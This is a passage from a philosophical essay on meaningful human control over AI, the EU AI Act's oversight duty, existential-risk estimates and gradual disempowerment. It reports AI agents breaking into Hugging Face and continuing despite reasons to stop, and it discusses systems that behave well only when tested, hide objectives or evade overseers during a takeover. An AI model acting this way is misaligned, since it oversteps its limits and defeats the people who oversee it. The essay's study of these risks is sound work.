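People can also have collective control over how technology shapes them. Hospitals, professional bodies and legislators, rather than individual radiologists, decide whether trainees learn to read scans without the program and whether the time it saves goes to patients or to a larger workload. Arzroomchilar and Novotný recall an example of Verbeek's that shows how collective control can fail while operational control works. Energy-saving light bulbs were cheap to run, so people put them in gardens and other places that used to be dark, and energy consumption rose instead of falling, even though every switch worked.

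### What meaningful human control requires

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners demanded it for decisions to use lethal force but didn't define it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define it for weapons, cars and other machines. They point out that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because somebody who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little.

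They build on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have causes. According to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. If a man with agoraphobia sees an excellent reason to go out and help somebody in the street, but his fear keeps him indoors, the process isn't responsive enough for him to be in control. On this view, a person can be in control even though her genes, childhood and job all influenced her. The influence of a mammography program on a radiologist is no different in principle, so a compatibilist can accept co-shaping and still say that the radiologist is in control.

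Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour follows both the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and would have been different if those facts or reasons had been different. They take this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose somebody watches a recording of last year's Wimbledon final, thinks it is live, and concludes that Roger Federer has won this year. Even if he has, the viewer doesn't know it, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

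One image classifier with a similar fault seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It gave the right answers but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A mammography program could go wrong in the same way if it learned to recognize the scanner at a clinic that treats the most serious cases.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but expect the commanders to deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so that no one has both kinds of understanding. The same could easily happen in a hospital, with a supplier who knows what a program misses and doctors who don't.

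Ordering commanders to take responsibility won't solve this. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider how accurate it is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could take it over and whether her staff could switch it off in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do all this at present.

Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee a good result, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. The definition also leaves open whose reasons a system should track. A program that a hospital has set to limit follow-up examinations might track the manager's reasons very well and the radiologist's badly.

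The account distinguishes influence that leaves people in control from influence that doesn't, a distinction mediation theory lacks. People subjected to brainwashing, subliminal persuasion or strong nudging are not in control, because their behaviour responds to somebody else's reasons. A program that shows the radiologist why it marked an area, and lets her disagree, influences her much as a good teacher would. If the supplier had secretly tuned it to make her order more of the supplier's tests, her decisions would serve the supplier. Both cases are co-shaping, so we can't tell whether she is in control just from knowing that the program shaped her judgement.

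### The duty of oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a form of operational control over systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

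The article requires overseers to be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much, so it doesn't assume that they are independent of the system. European law thus accepts part of what mediation theorists say, but it requires little in response, because people can be aware of an influence and still give in to it. For instance, when Röttger and colleagues warned writers about AI paragraphs, the warning made no reliable difference.

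The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed obligations and explains that technical standards, guidelines and national authorities have to be ready first. The deadline is now 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, a group that includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review. A mammography program would normally count as a medical device, so its supplier has almost two more years. Other medical device rules apply in the meantime.

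### How reliance weakens oversight

Even an overseer with every power in Article 14 has to notice that something is wrong. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with advice the radiologists believed came from an AI system, some of it deliberately wrong. When the advice was right, radiologists at all experience levels rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

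Wrong advice was much more common in the experiment than it would be with a good program, so the percentages don't carry over to a hospital. But a better program could make the problem worse, because people who rarely see a system fail have more reason to trust it and less practice at catching its mistakes.

Relying on AI may also reduce what doctors can do without it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% after. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall. If the AI was the cause, doctors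 became less able to check its work within months of getting it.

Mediation theory would predict this sort of effect, and once someone has measured it, a hospital can act on it. Radiologists can record their own opinion before they see the program's. Managers can slip in scans with known cancers to find out who misses them, or send some scans to a second reader who never sees the program's marks. Airports similarly use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of luggage to keep screeners alert.

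But more overruling isn't always better. If the program is more accurate than the radiologist, patients will on average do worse when she overrules it based on the same image. She has a better reason to overrule it if she has information the program wasn't given, such as a lump the patient has felt.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a comparable case, a system that steers aircraft away from collisions. Pilots normally defer to it in an emergency because everything happens in a split second, so their control depends largely on checks that they and others made before the flight. The radiologist's control may likewise depend less on what she decides about this scan than on whether someone tested the program on patients like hers.

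### Who decides how the program changes doctors

Hospitals and professional bodies have to decide on such tests and safeguards together, and the challenge to control applies to their decisions too. The senior doctors who plan the training of radiologists may have used the program for years, and they may have stopped valuing a skill because hardly anyone around them still has it. No committee can escape this kind of influence, but it doesn't need to. It can include people whom the program has influenced differently, such as patients, doctors from hospitals that don't use it, and its critics. It can also look at results that don't depend on opinions of the program, such as how many women are found to have cancer within two years of an all-clear.

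Control also depends on a machine's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could be under meaningful human control on roads that keep cyclists away from it. But engineers would then be meeting the tracking condition by rearranging shared streets, and people's lives, to suit the car, and cyclists might reasonably object. Tracking and tracing can't settle whether to accept this arrangement, which is a matter for collective control.

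### Systems that might resist

A mammography program does nothing to stop the radiologist from overruling it. Arzroomchilar and Novotný object that Verbeek's account of moral agency leaves no room to distinguish a knife from an autonomous car, and such differences matter especially for control. Recording an opinion first or adding a second reader helps an overseer who is tired, trusting or out of practice, but people who fear a takeover are also thinking of a system that predicts what its overseers will check and adapts.

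The tracking condition covers such a system, at least as a definition. Like the classifier that relied on snow, a system that behaves well only when it detects a test gets the right results for the wrong reason, and it would behave differently once the test was over. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were more like the man with agoraphobia, since many of them recognized a reason to stop but carried on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can therefore explain why neither kind of system is under meaningful human control. But they also say that a system should respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", which is much harder to achieve. Testers can easily check the classifier with a photograph of a husky in the snow, but they will find it much harder to convince a capable system that nobody is watching.

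Tracing helps less. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) writes that the purpose of meaningful human control is to avoid responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that tracing should also ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent accidents. These aims are sensible, but the head of an AI company could understand a system's dangers, accept full responsibility for it, do everything she could to prevent an accident and still be unable to stop it. A risk thinker would say that she had lost control, even though everyone would know whom to blame.

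Operational control over systems like the mammography program is therefore coherent and achievable, provided that somebody keeps testing the doctors as well as the program. Operational control over systems that might work against their overseers is also coherent, but nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm that they have it. Calling such control an illusion because humans and AI shape each other would be a mistake, since it would treat a problem that researchers may be able to solve as a permanent fact about human beings.

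Control could also fail even if the system accepted every correction. People might become unwilling to correct it because it flattered them, or unable to because they no longer understood the work it did for them. To detect this, researchers would have to test the overseers, for example by giving them a system with a known fault. Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, and three out of four teams of investigators found it. But those investigators knew they were looking for something, and people who had relied on the system for months with no reason to suspect it might do much worse.

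## Can accompaniment cope with unlikely but irreversible disasters?

Accompaniment can't correct an irreversible disaster, because correction requires people who are still able to act. It can make such a disaster less likely if accompaniers start early and refuse steps that nobody could undo. Not knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is doesn't make it safe to learn from mistakes as they happen. Critics of the risk argument are right that nobody knows the likelihood, since serious estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

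### Repair needs someone to do it

The random checks proposed in the Leiden workshop assume that the triage algorithm will sometimes be wrong. A patient might even die from its mistake, but the nurses and developers would still be there to change the algorithm for the next patient. Accompaniment in general works only if someone survives each failure and still has the power to make adjustments.

Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error fails for dangers of this kind. People learned to deal with wild animals, fires and car crashes by seeing what went wrong, limiting the damage and improving. Most safety rules came from fatal accidents that other people learned from, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Bostrom concluded that people have to foresee such a danger and pay to prevent it before it happens even once, though they may never learn whether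 the expense was necessary.

One of his examples is the first atomic bomb. Before the 1945 test, some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They couldn't safely find out by trying, but they had a good theory of nuclear reactions, and they concluded from their calculations that it wouldn't. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a very capable system will do, so foresight is harder for them, and trial and error is no safer.

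People might also survive a disaster that they cannot reverse. In a 2024 interview for a German journal of technology assessment, Heil and von Wendt discussed one way this could happen. Karl von Wendt, a novelist with a doctorate on AI, calls an AI system uncontrollable if it can get round every measure people take to correct or stop its decisions. It might do so because it is more intelligent than they are, or because it has spread through their computer networks like a virus. People might then understand exactly what had gone wrong and still be unable to change it.

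The fact that humanity has survived every technology so far is also little comfort. Ihde's list of failed predictions could only include false predictions of the end of the world, because nobody would be left to compile the list after a correct one.

A sum with invented numbers shows the limits of repair. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that AI causes a loss nobody can undo, and that this chance never changes. The chance of getting through one year is then 0.995, and the chance of getting through fifty is 0.995 multiplied by itself fifty times. The chance of disaster at some point in those fifty years is

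1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22,

or about 22%. Over a hundred years it is 39%. Now suppose that accompaniers repair every ordinary harm within a week. The total is still 22%, because the sum counts only the harms that nobody can repair.

The total chance of disaster falls only if something lowers the yearly chance. If the yearly chance halves every ten years, the total over fifty years is about 9%, and it stays below 10% however long the period. Repairing ordinary harms could lower the yearly chance if the faults behind small accidents also cause large ones. The most important disagreement between people who trust accompaniment and people who don't is over whether small and large accidents share these causes.

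### Fearing the worst on purpose

Verbeek has called fear a poor counsellor, but the philosopher Hans Jonas thought it could be a good one. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear", in which people deliberately imagine the worst a technology might do to find out what they want to protect. Someone may not realize how much she values privacy, for example, until she pictures life without it. Jonas meant a fear that takes effort, not panic, because many of the people at risk have not been born and nobody feels afraid for them spontaneously. He thought we have a duty to picture the harm and let the picture affect us.

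Jonas wanted people deciding about a technology to give a forecast of disaster more weight than a forecast of success. One of his reasons resembles Bostrom's. Evolution moves in small steps and can withstand many mistakes, whereas modern technology moves in large, fast steps that leave little time for correction. He also had a moral reason. A person may gamble with her own savings, but nobody may stake the existence of humanity, which doesn't belong to them. Jonas thought people could be justified in risking everything to escape the worst evil, but not to improve a tolerable life. By that standard, the promise of new medicines wouldn't justify building a system that might end human life.

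Jonas's rule gives little help when acting and not acting are both frightening. If an AI system might cause a pandemic but might also help to stop one, fear is a reason both to build it and not to build it. Jonas also thought that the mere possibility of the worst outcome should count heavily, so someone could nearly veto a technology just by imagining a disaster it might cause.

In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), or "For an enlightened catastrophism", the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued that the main obstacle to preventing a disaster is that people often know it is coming but don't believe what they know. The disaster seems impossible until it happens, and then seems to have been inevitable. Dupuy was dissatisfied with the precautionary principle because it deals with a lack of knowledge, and more research doesn't make people believe what they already know. He proposed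 that people think of the catastrophe as already fixed in the future and then work to prevent it.

That sounds contradictory, since nobody can prevent a fixed event. Dupuy illustrates the idea with a story by the philosopher Günther Anders, in which Noah is tired of warning people who don't listen. He puts on mourning clothes and tells his neighbours that he is grieving for the people who died tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that what Noah said may turn out false. The neighbours had heard the forecast many times, but they acted only when Noah made them look back on the disaster as if it had already happened.

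In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) discusses Anders, Hannah Arendt and Heidegger together and finds in their work much of what existential risk researchers believe they were the first to notice. So the fear that technology might end humanity is present in the philosophical tradition that Ihde and Verbeek came from, even if they left it behind.

Disbelief is less clearly the problem with AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Dupuy might answer that nobody who really believed this would go to work the next morning. Coxon's own explanation, reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill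 Humans* (2026), is that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are in a race to get there first. If he is right, a more vivid picture of the disaster would change little, and an agreement among the competitors would help more.

Philosophers in the Low Countries, where mediation theory has been especially influential, don't all share Verbeek's impatience with extreme scenarios. Lode Lauwaert (2025), who works at KU Leuven in Belgium and is one of Swoboda's co-authors, takes them seriously in *Wat niemand ons vertelt (ook ChatGPT niet)* ("What Nobody Tells Us, Not Even ChatGPT"), while describing himself as a techno-optimist. He says he has changed his mind about AI and now thinks that entrepreneurs in a "tech bubble" and philosophers in an "ethics bubble" have misled the public by concentrating on AI's benefits and on familiar problems such as discrimination and disinformation.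 This reverses the distraction argument and needs the same sort of evidence about where attention went and why.

In his book, Lauwaert discusses superintelligence, but also bioterrorism, AI in the control of nuclear weapons, accidents as companies race one another, and abuses of power by those companies. Many of these dangers involve particular people using AI in a particular place, so an accompanier could work on them. Lauwaert gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 disregarded a computer's warning of incoming American missiles because he found it implausible. In a modern command centre, an accompanier would ask whether officers who rely on AI advice still have the time and confidence to doubt it. But she would have to ask before the system went into service, because a nuclear war would leave no chance to improve the next version.

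Lauwaert rejects a complete halt to AI development. In a dialogue he made up for the book, an AI researcher wants to pause only the work that could lead to superintelligence. Her friend doubts that countries and companies would agree to stop. She reminds him that governments banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though an industry worth billions depended on them.

### How far the estimates diverge

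How much weight these fears deserve depends partly on how likely the disaster is, and informed people disagree widely about that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports one of the most recent detailed surveys. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. They answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

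An earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The "concerned" group were experts in the field, and the "skeptical" group were mainly superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a similar question from a 2023 survey answered by 1,321 AI researchers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects personal estimates from several researchers who have worked at AI companies.

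| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Skeptical" group | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| "Concerned" group | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Median expert, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% |
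| Median expert, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Within three years | 70% |

The outcomes in the table aren't equally bad. The death of a tenth of humanity would be horrifying, but the survivors might recover, as Europeans did after the Black Death killed a larger share of them, so the experts surveyed in 2026 would presumably give extinction a lower figure. Other studies set an even lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but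 the study's definition of catastrophic included financial losses of over $100 billion, less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

The answers also depend on who replies and how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from the "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the survey's estimates of risk are too high. Researchers who expect a lot from AI may also be more likely to answer surveys about it, a problem that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says affects the whole field. Among people who chose to attend an event on the subject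 at Harvard University, the median estimate was around 50%.

Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 7.8% found it not at all plausible. The survey doesn't settle the matter, because the sample is small and the percentages are shares of respondents rather than estimates of how likely the risk is.

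Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade seemed not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, applies a stricter standard in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Her criticism is fair about the precise figures, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to estimate from, whereas an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires.

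The disagreement changes the fifty-year calculation. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 10% for rapid progress comes to about 0.14% a year, less than a third of the invented 0.5%. The skeptical group's 0.12% would total less than 0.1% over fifty years. Someone who trusts the skeptics' figure can reasonably care more about hospital algorithms than about AI takeover, but having no idea which group is right doesn't justify treating the higher figure as zero.

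### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

Another objection is that risk thinkers can justify anything by multiplying a tiny chance by a vast harm. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom took 10¹⁶ as a conservative figure for the number of human lives the Earth could still support. He then considered reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. The expected benefit is

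10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸,

or a hundred million lives. On this reasoning, a barely measurable reduction in risk would be worth more than most of what hospitals do, and a government could use it to defend spying on every programmer in the country.

Bostrom knew that such reasoning can go wrong. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), he imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet.

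This is a strong objection to arguments that depend on such numbers, but the case for preparing for an AI catastrophe can be made without them. A 1% chance that AI kills all 8.3 billion people now alive amounts to 83 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. People insure their houses against fires less likely than that. If the chance is one in a billion, however, the expected deaths fall to about eight, and a good road safety campaign would save more people. So risk thinkers can't rely on the size of the harm alone. They have to give reasons to think the chance isn't minute, such as failures in tests of existing systems. They also have to count the drawbacks of prevention, including any cures delayed by stopping research.

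### Chances to intervene

Some critics think a takeover is unlikely because people would have many opportunities to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. According to the argument, before a superintelligent system could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the electricity and chips it needs, automate the entire economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building a malevolent, all-powerful computer in the first place. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023, however, he was speaking of an existential risk, mainly from malicious use.

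Having several checkpoints may add less protection than it seems to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people have an 80% chance of stopping the disaster at each of the five. If the checkpoints are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But they might fail for a common reason, for example because every company is afraid of falling behind. In the worst case, if one fails they all do, and the chance of disaster is 20%, the same as with a single checkpoint.

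Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in the checkpoints that come after superintelligence. They think such a system could make money on financial markets, win people over, break into military networks and hide copies of itself. This conclusion follows too easily from the definition of superintelligence, which already includes superhuman planning and persuasion. Less capable systems will probably come first, and people may be able to stop those. Intelligence also doesn't remove physical obstacles. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that anyone making a virus has to get the sequence, temperature and order of assembly right, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. A system that had to experiment in a laboratory would give people more chances to notice what it was doing.

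Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, but it works only if developers recognize a dangerous system in time and all agree not to build it. They point out that no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter called for. Events in 2026 are somewhat more encouraging. OpenAI paused some of its training, and on 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. But Anthropic had already released those models, and neither step held back the whole industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies write that the world lacks the tools to slow the most advanced work everywhere at once, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

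### Resilience and steps nobody can undo

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend something close to accompaniment on a larger scale. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations must change how they work before they can make much use of it. They expect companies to give a system important tasks only after it has done well at lesser ones, so people discover most faults while the stakes are low. They doubt that anyone can give a useful probability for an AI catastrophe, and prefer policies that would help whether or not one is likely.

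They call their overall approach resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The approach includes better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and systems for reporting accidents. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, partly because a single failure would then do more damage.

Resilience can reduce the yearly chance in the sum, because it stops some accidents from becoming irreparable disasters. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents when they broke in, shut them out and carried on. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this as a success. But most of the agents ran on a research model that no customer had yet trusted with any task, so the gradual process in which a system earns important tasks hadn't started.

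Experts expect worse accidents than this one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Some forecasters thought such events would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, while others were less hopeful. If small disasters come first and governments respond to them, accompaniers will have something to learn from, but they would get no such warning from a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it.

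Accompaniers can't know in advance which kind of system they have, but they can ask whether each step could be reversed. If a triage algorithm fails, the hospital can switch it off, so Verbeek and Tijink can reasonably ask "how?" before "yes or no?". When a laboratory wants to let a system direct its own training, or an army wants to connect one to its missiles, "yes or no?" should come first, and the answer should stay "no" until someone shows how people would recover from a mistake.

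Von Wendt would go further and stop work on general-purpose systems until people know how to control them. In the meantime, developers would build specialized ones like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and doesn't make long-term plans. That would mean giving up a great deal, since many current uses of AI depend on general-purpose systems. Specialized systems can also still help somebody design a weapon. But if AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape wrongly, a biologist can check the prediction in the laboratory and try again.

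## Does gradual disempowerment bring the two sides together?

Accounts of gradual disempowerment bring mediation theorists and people who fear AI much closer together, but they don't settle the dispute. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces human participation step by step, without a takeover or any machine turning against people. The damage comes from uses of AI that people choose and often like. The two sides could still disagree about whether such a loss would be permanent. They also need a way to tell a loss from a mere change, which is difficult if technology has always helped shape what people want.

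### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers two explanations for why economies, governments and cultures give most people at least some of what they want. People steer these institutions on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people. A company needs workers, a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a song or a belief spreads only if people repeat it. Leaders who treat people badly enough lose that support, so they have a reason to look after people even when nobody forces them to.

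AI could remove that dependence. If machines do a job better and more cheaply, a manager who keeps human staff out of loyalty will lose business to one who doesn't. Deliberate steering would then weaken too, because customers without wages have little to spend and voters whom nobody needs have less to bargain with. Some institutions already reward harm, as when a company profits from a product people can't stop using. AI systems might pursue those rewards more effectively than human employees, who sometimes hesitate.

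The gradual disempowerment argument doesn't depend on the takeover argument's premise that training may give an AI system the wrong goals. People could lose influence over society as a whole even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gets 80 of every 100 euros of its revenue from taxes on wages. A programme of schools and clinics costs 5 euros and raises wages by a tenth, which brings in another 8. The government has a financial reason to fund the programme even if no minister cares about children. If companies then replace most of their workers, and the government comes to rely mainly on taxing profits, wages might supply only 20 euros. The same programme would bring in 2 euros, for a net loss of 3. A government can therefore lose one of its reasons to invest in its citizens without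 anyone becoming more callous.

Voters may still insist on schools, but the government might also automate its offices and security forces. Officials and soldiers have sometimes refused orders, and the chance that they will limits what rulers can do to everyone else. Rulers with automated police would have less to fear from a crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on oil or other natural resources and need little tax from their citizens. Rulers of these states are often less accountable, though political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to the oil. Norway became rich from oil and remained democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Many countries developing advanced AI also have elections and courts, so Norway may be the better comparison for them. But Norwegians still work, pay income tax and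 serve in the army, so we can't learn even from Norway what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens.

Governments also support pensioners, whose labour they don't need. This is some evidence that people can keep their influence after they stop working. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and the workers who pay for them expect to retire too.

A change in one institution can make changes in the others worse. Companies that pay most of the taxes gain more say over the law, and they can pay for AI-written news and entertainment that makes automation look natural. Protecting people in one area may also only shift the burden to another. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job, for example, people depend more on the government while it depends less on them.

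People might get richer for a while even as they lose influence, but in the worst case they could become unable to get the resources they need to stay alive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, from displaced workers to people who can't afford basic necessities, and classifies it as unintentional and caused by many AI systems. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after companies have built the systems, by managing how society adopts them and making sure people's needs are met. That is sensible, but the government would have to do most of this and remain willing to do it.

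### Earlier accounts of slow failure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described something similar six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He started from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expected AI to make people much better at pursuing easily measured goals, which would then replace what people actually care about. Police forces, for instance, might reduce complaints by suppressing them. People would keep correcting the measurements until the system became too complicated for them to understand, and they might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

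Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He thought it might end in a bang if some systems had learned to seek influence and behaved well only until people could no longer recover from the systems' failure. He presented both as problems that would arise if developers failed to build systems that try to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that failure, so better training methods would answer less of it.

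In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. A risk is decisive if it consists of a sudden, very large event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, and accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse that people can't recover from.

She illustrates accumulative risk with a story, set in 2040, about problems that might each have been manageable separately. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, governments watch everyone, and fake videos have made people distrust the news. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

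Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is stronger evidence that crises spread than that they make recovery impossible, since most economies were growing again within two years. Those connections also helped, because they let countries share vaccine research.

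Her story ends in a breakdown, while in *Gradual Disempowerment* everything may keep running smoothly but no longer serve people. Her account is more relevant to the distraction argument, though. If surveillance and disinformation can be stages towards an existential catastrophe, money spent on countering them also reduces existential risk, and the two causes compete less than both camps suppose. This wouldn't apply to every present harm, or to a sudden takeover.

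### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the main fault of the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh is that people are rather passive in them. He accuses both of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He objects that feedback in their accounts always makes things worse and never slows them down.

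Jedlička's history includes plenty of resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks highly skilled employees may organize better than those workers did. He also argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology, true or not, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. If the public blames AI for layoffs, the real cause may matter little. He expects countries to go different ways because their laws and institutions differ, so he thinks people are unlikely to lose influence everywhere at once. The greatest upheaval might be what he calls a social singularity, caused by people expecting very powerful AI before anybody has built it.

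He is right that the accounts should include more conflict, but his examples also support the people he criticizes. The army put down the English machine-breakers. American film and television writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use because the studios couldn't make programmes for long without them. A strike by people whose work AI can do equally well would cost their employer very little. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while companies and governments still need the people who resist.

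The appeal to competition in *Gradual Disempowerment* also resembles Ellul's belief that the most efficient method wins, which Ihde rejected. Ihde's example of the reaper factory shows that efficiency doesn't decide everything, but it is hardly reassuring here, because the managers paid extra to have workers they could easily replace. Their successors might bring in AI for the same reason, even for jobs it does badly.

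*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a follow-up, blames short-sighted government. It argues that when AI systems direct resources to whatever is most noticeable, institutions start to see human deliberation as a slow and costly step and remove it. This is plausible for an overworked office, but short-sightedness can't be the whole explanation, since a finance ministry with excellent foresight would make the same calculation about schools and wages.

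### What people hand over to a chatbot

A whole society's loss of influence would be hard to observe, but researchers have looked for smaller signs of it in people's conversations with AI. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain worked with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Douglas and Duvenaud also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

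The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Since a transcript seldom shows what somebody values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user left one decision after another to Claude. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries.

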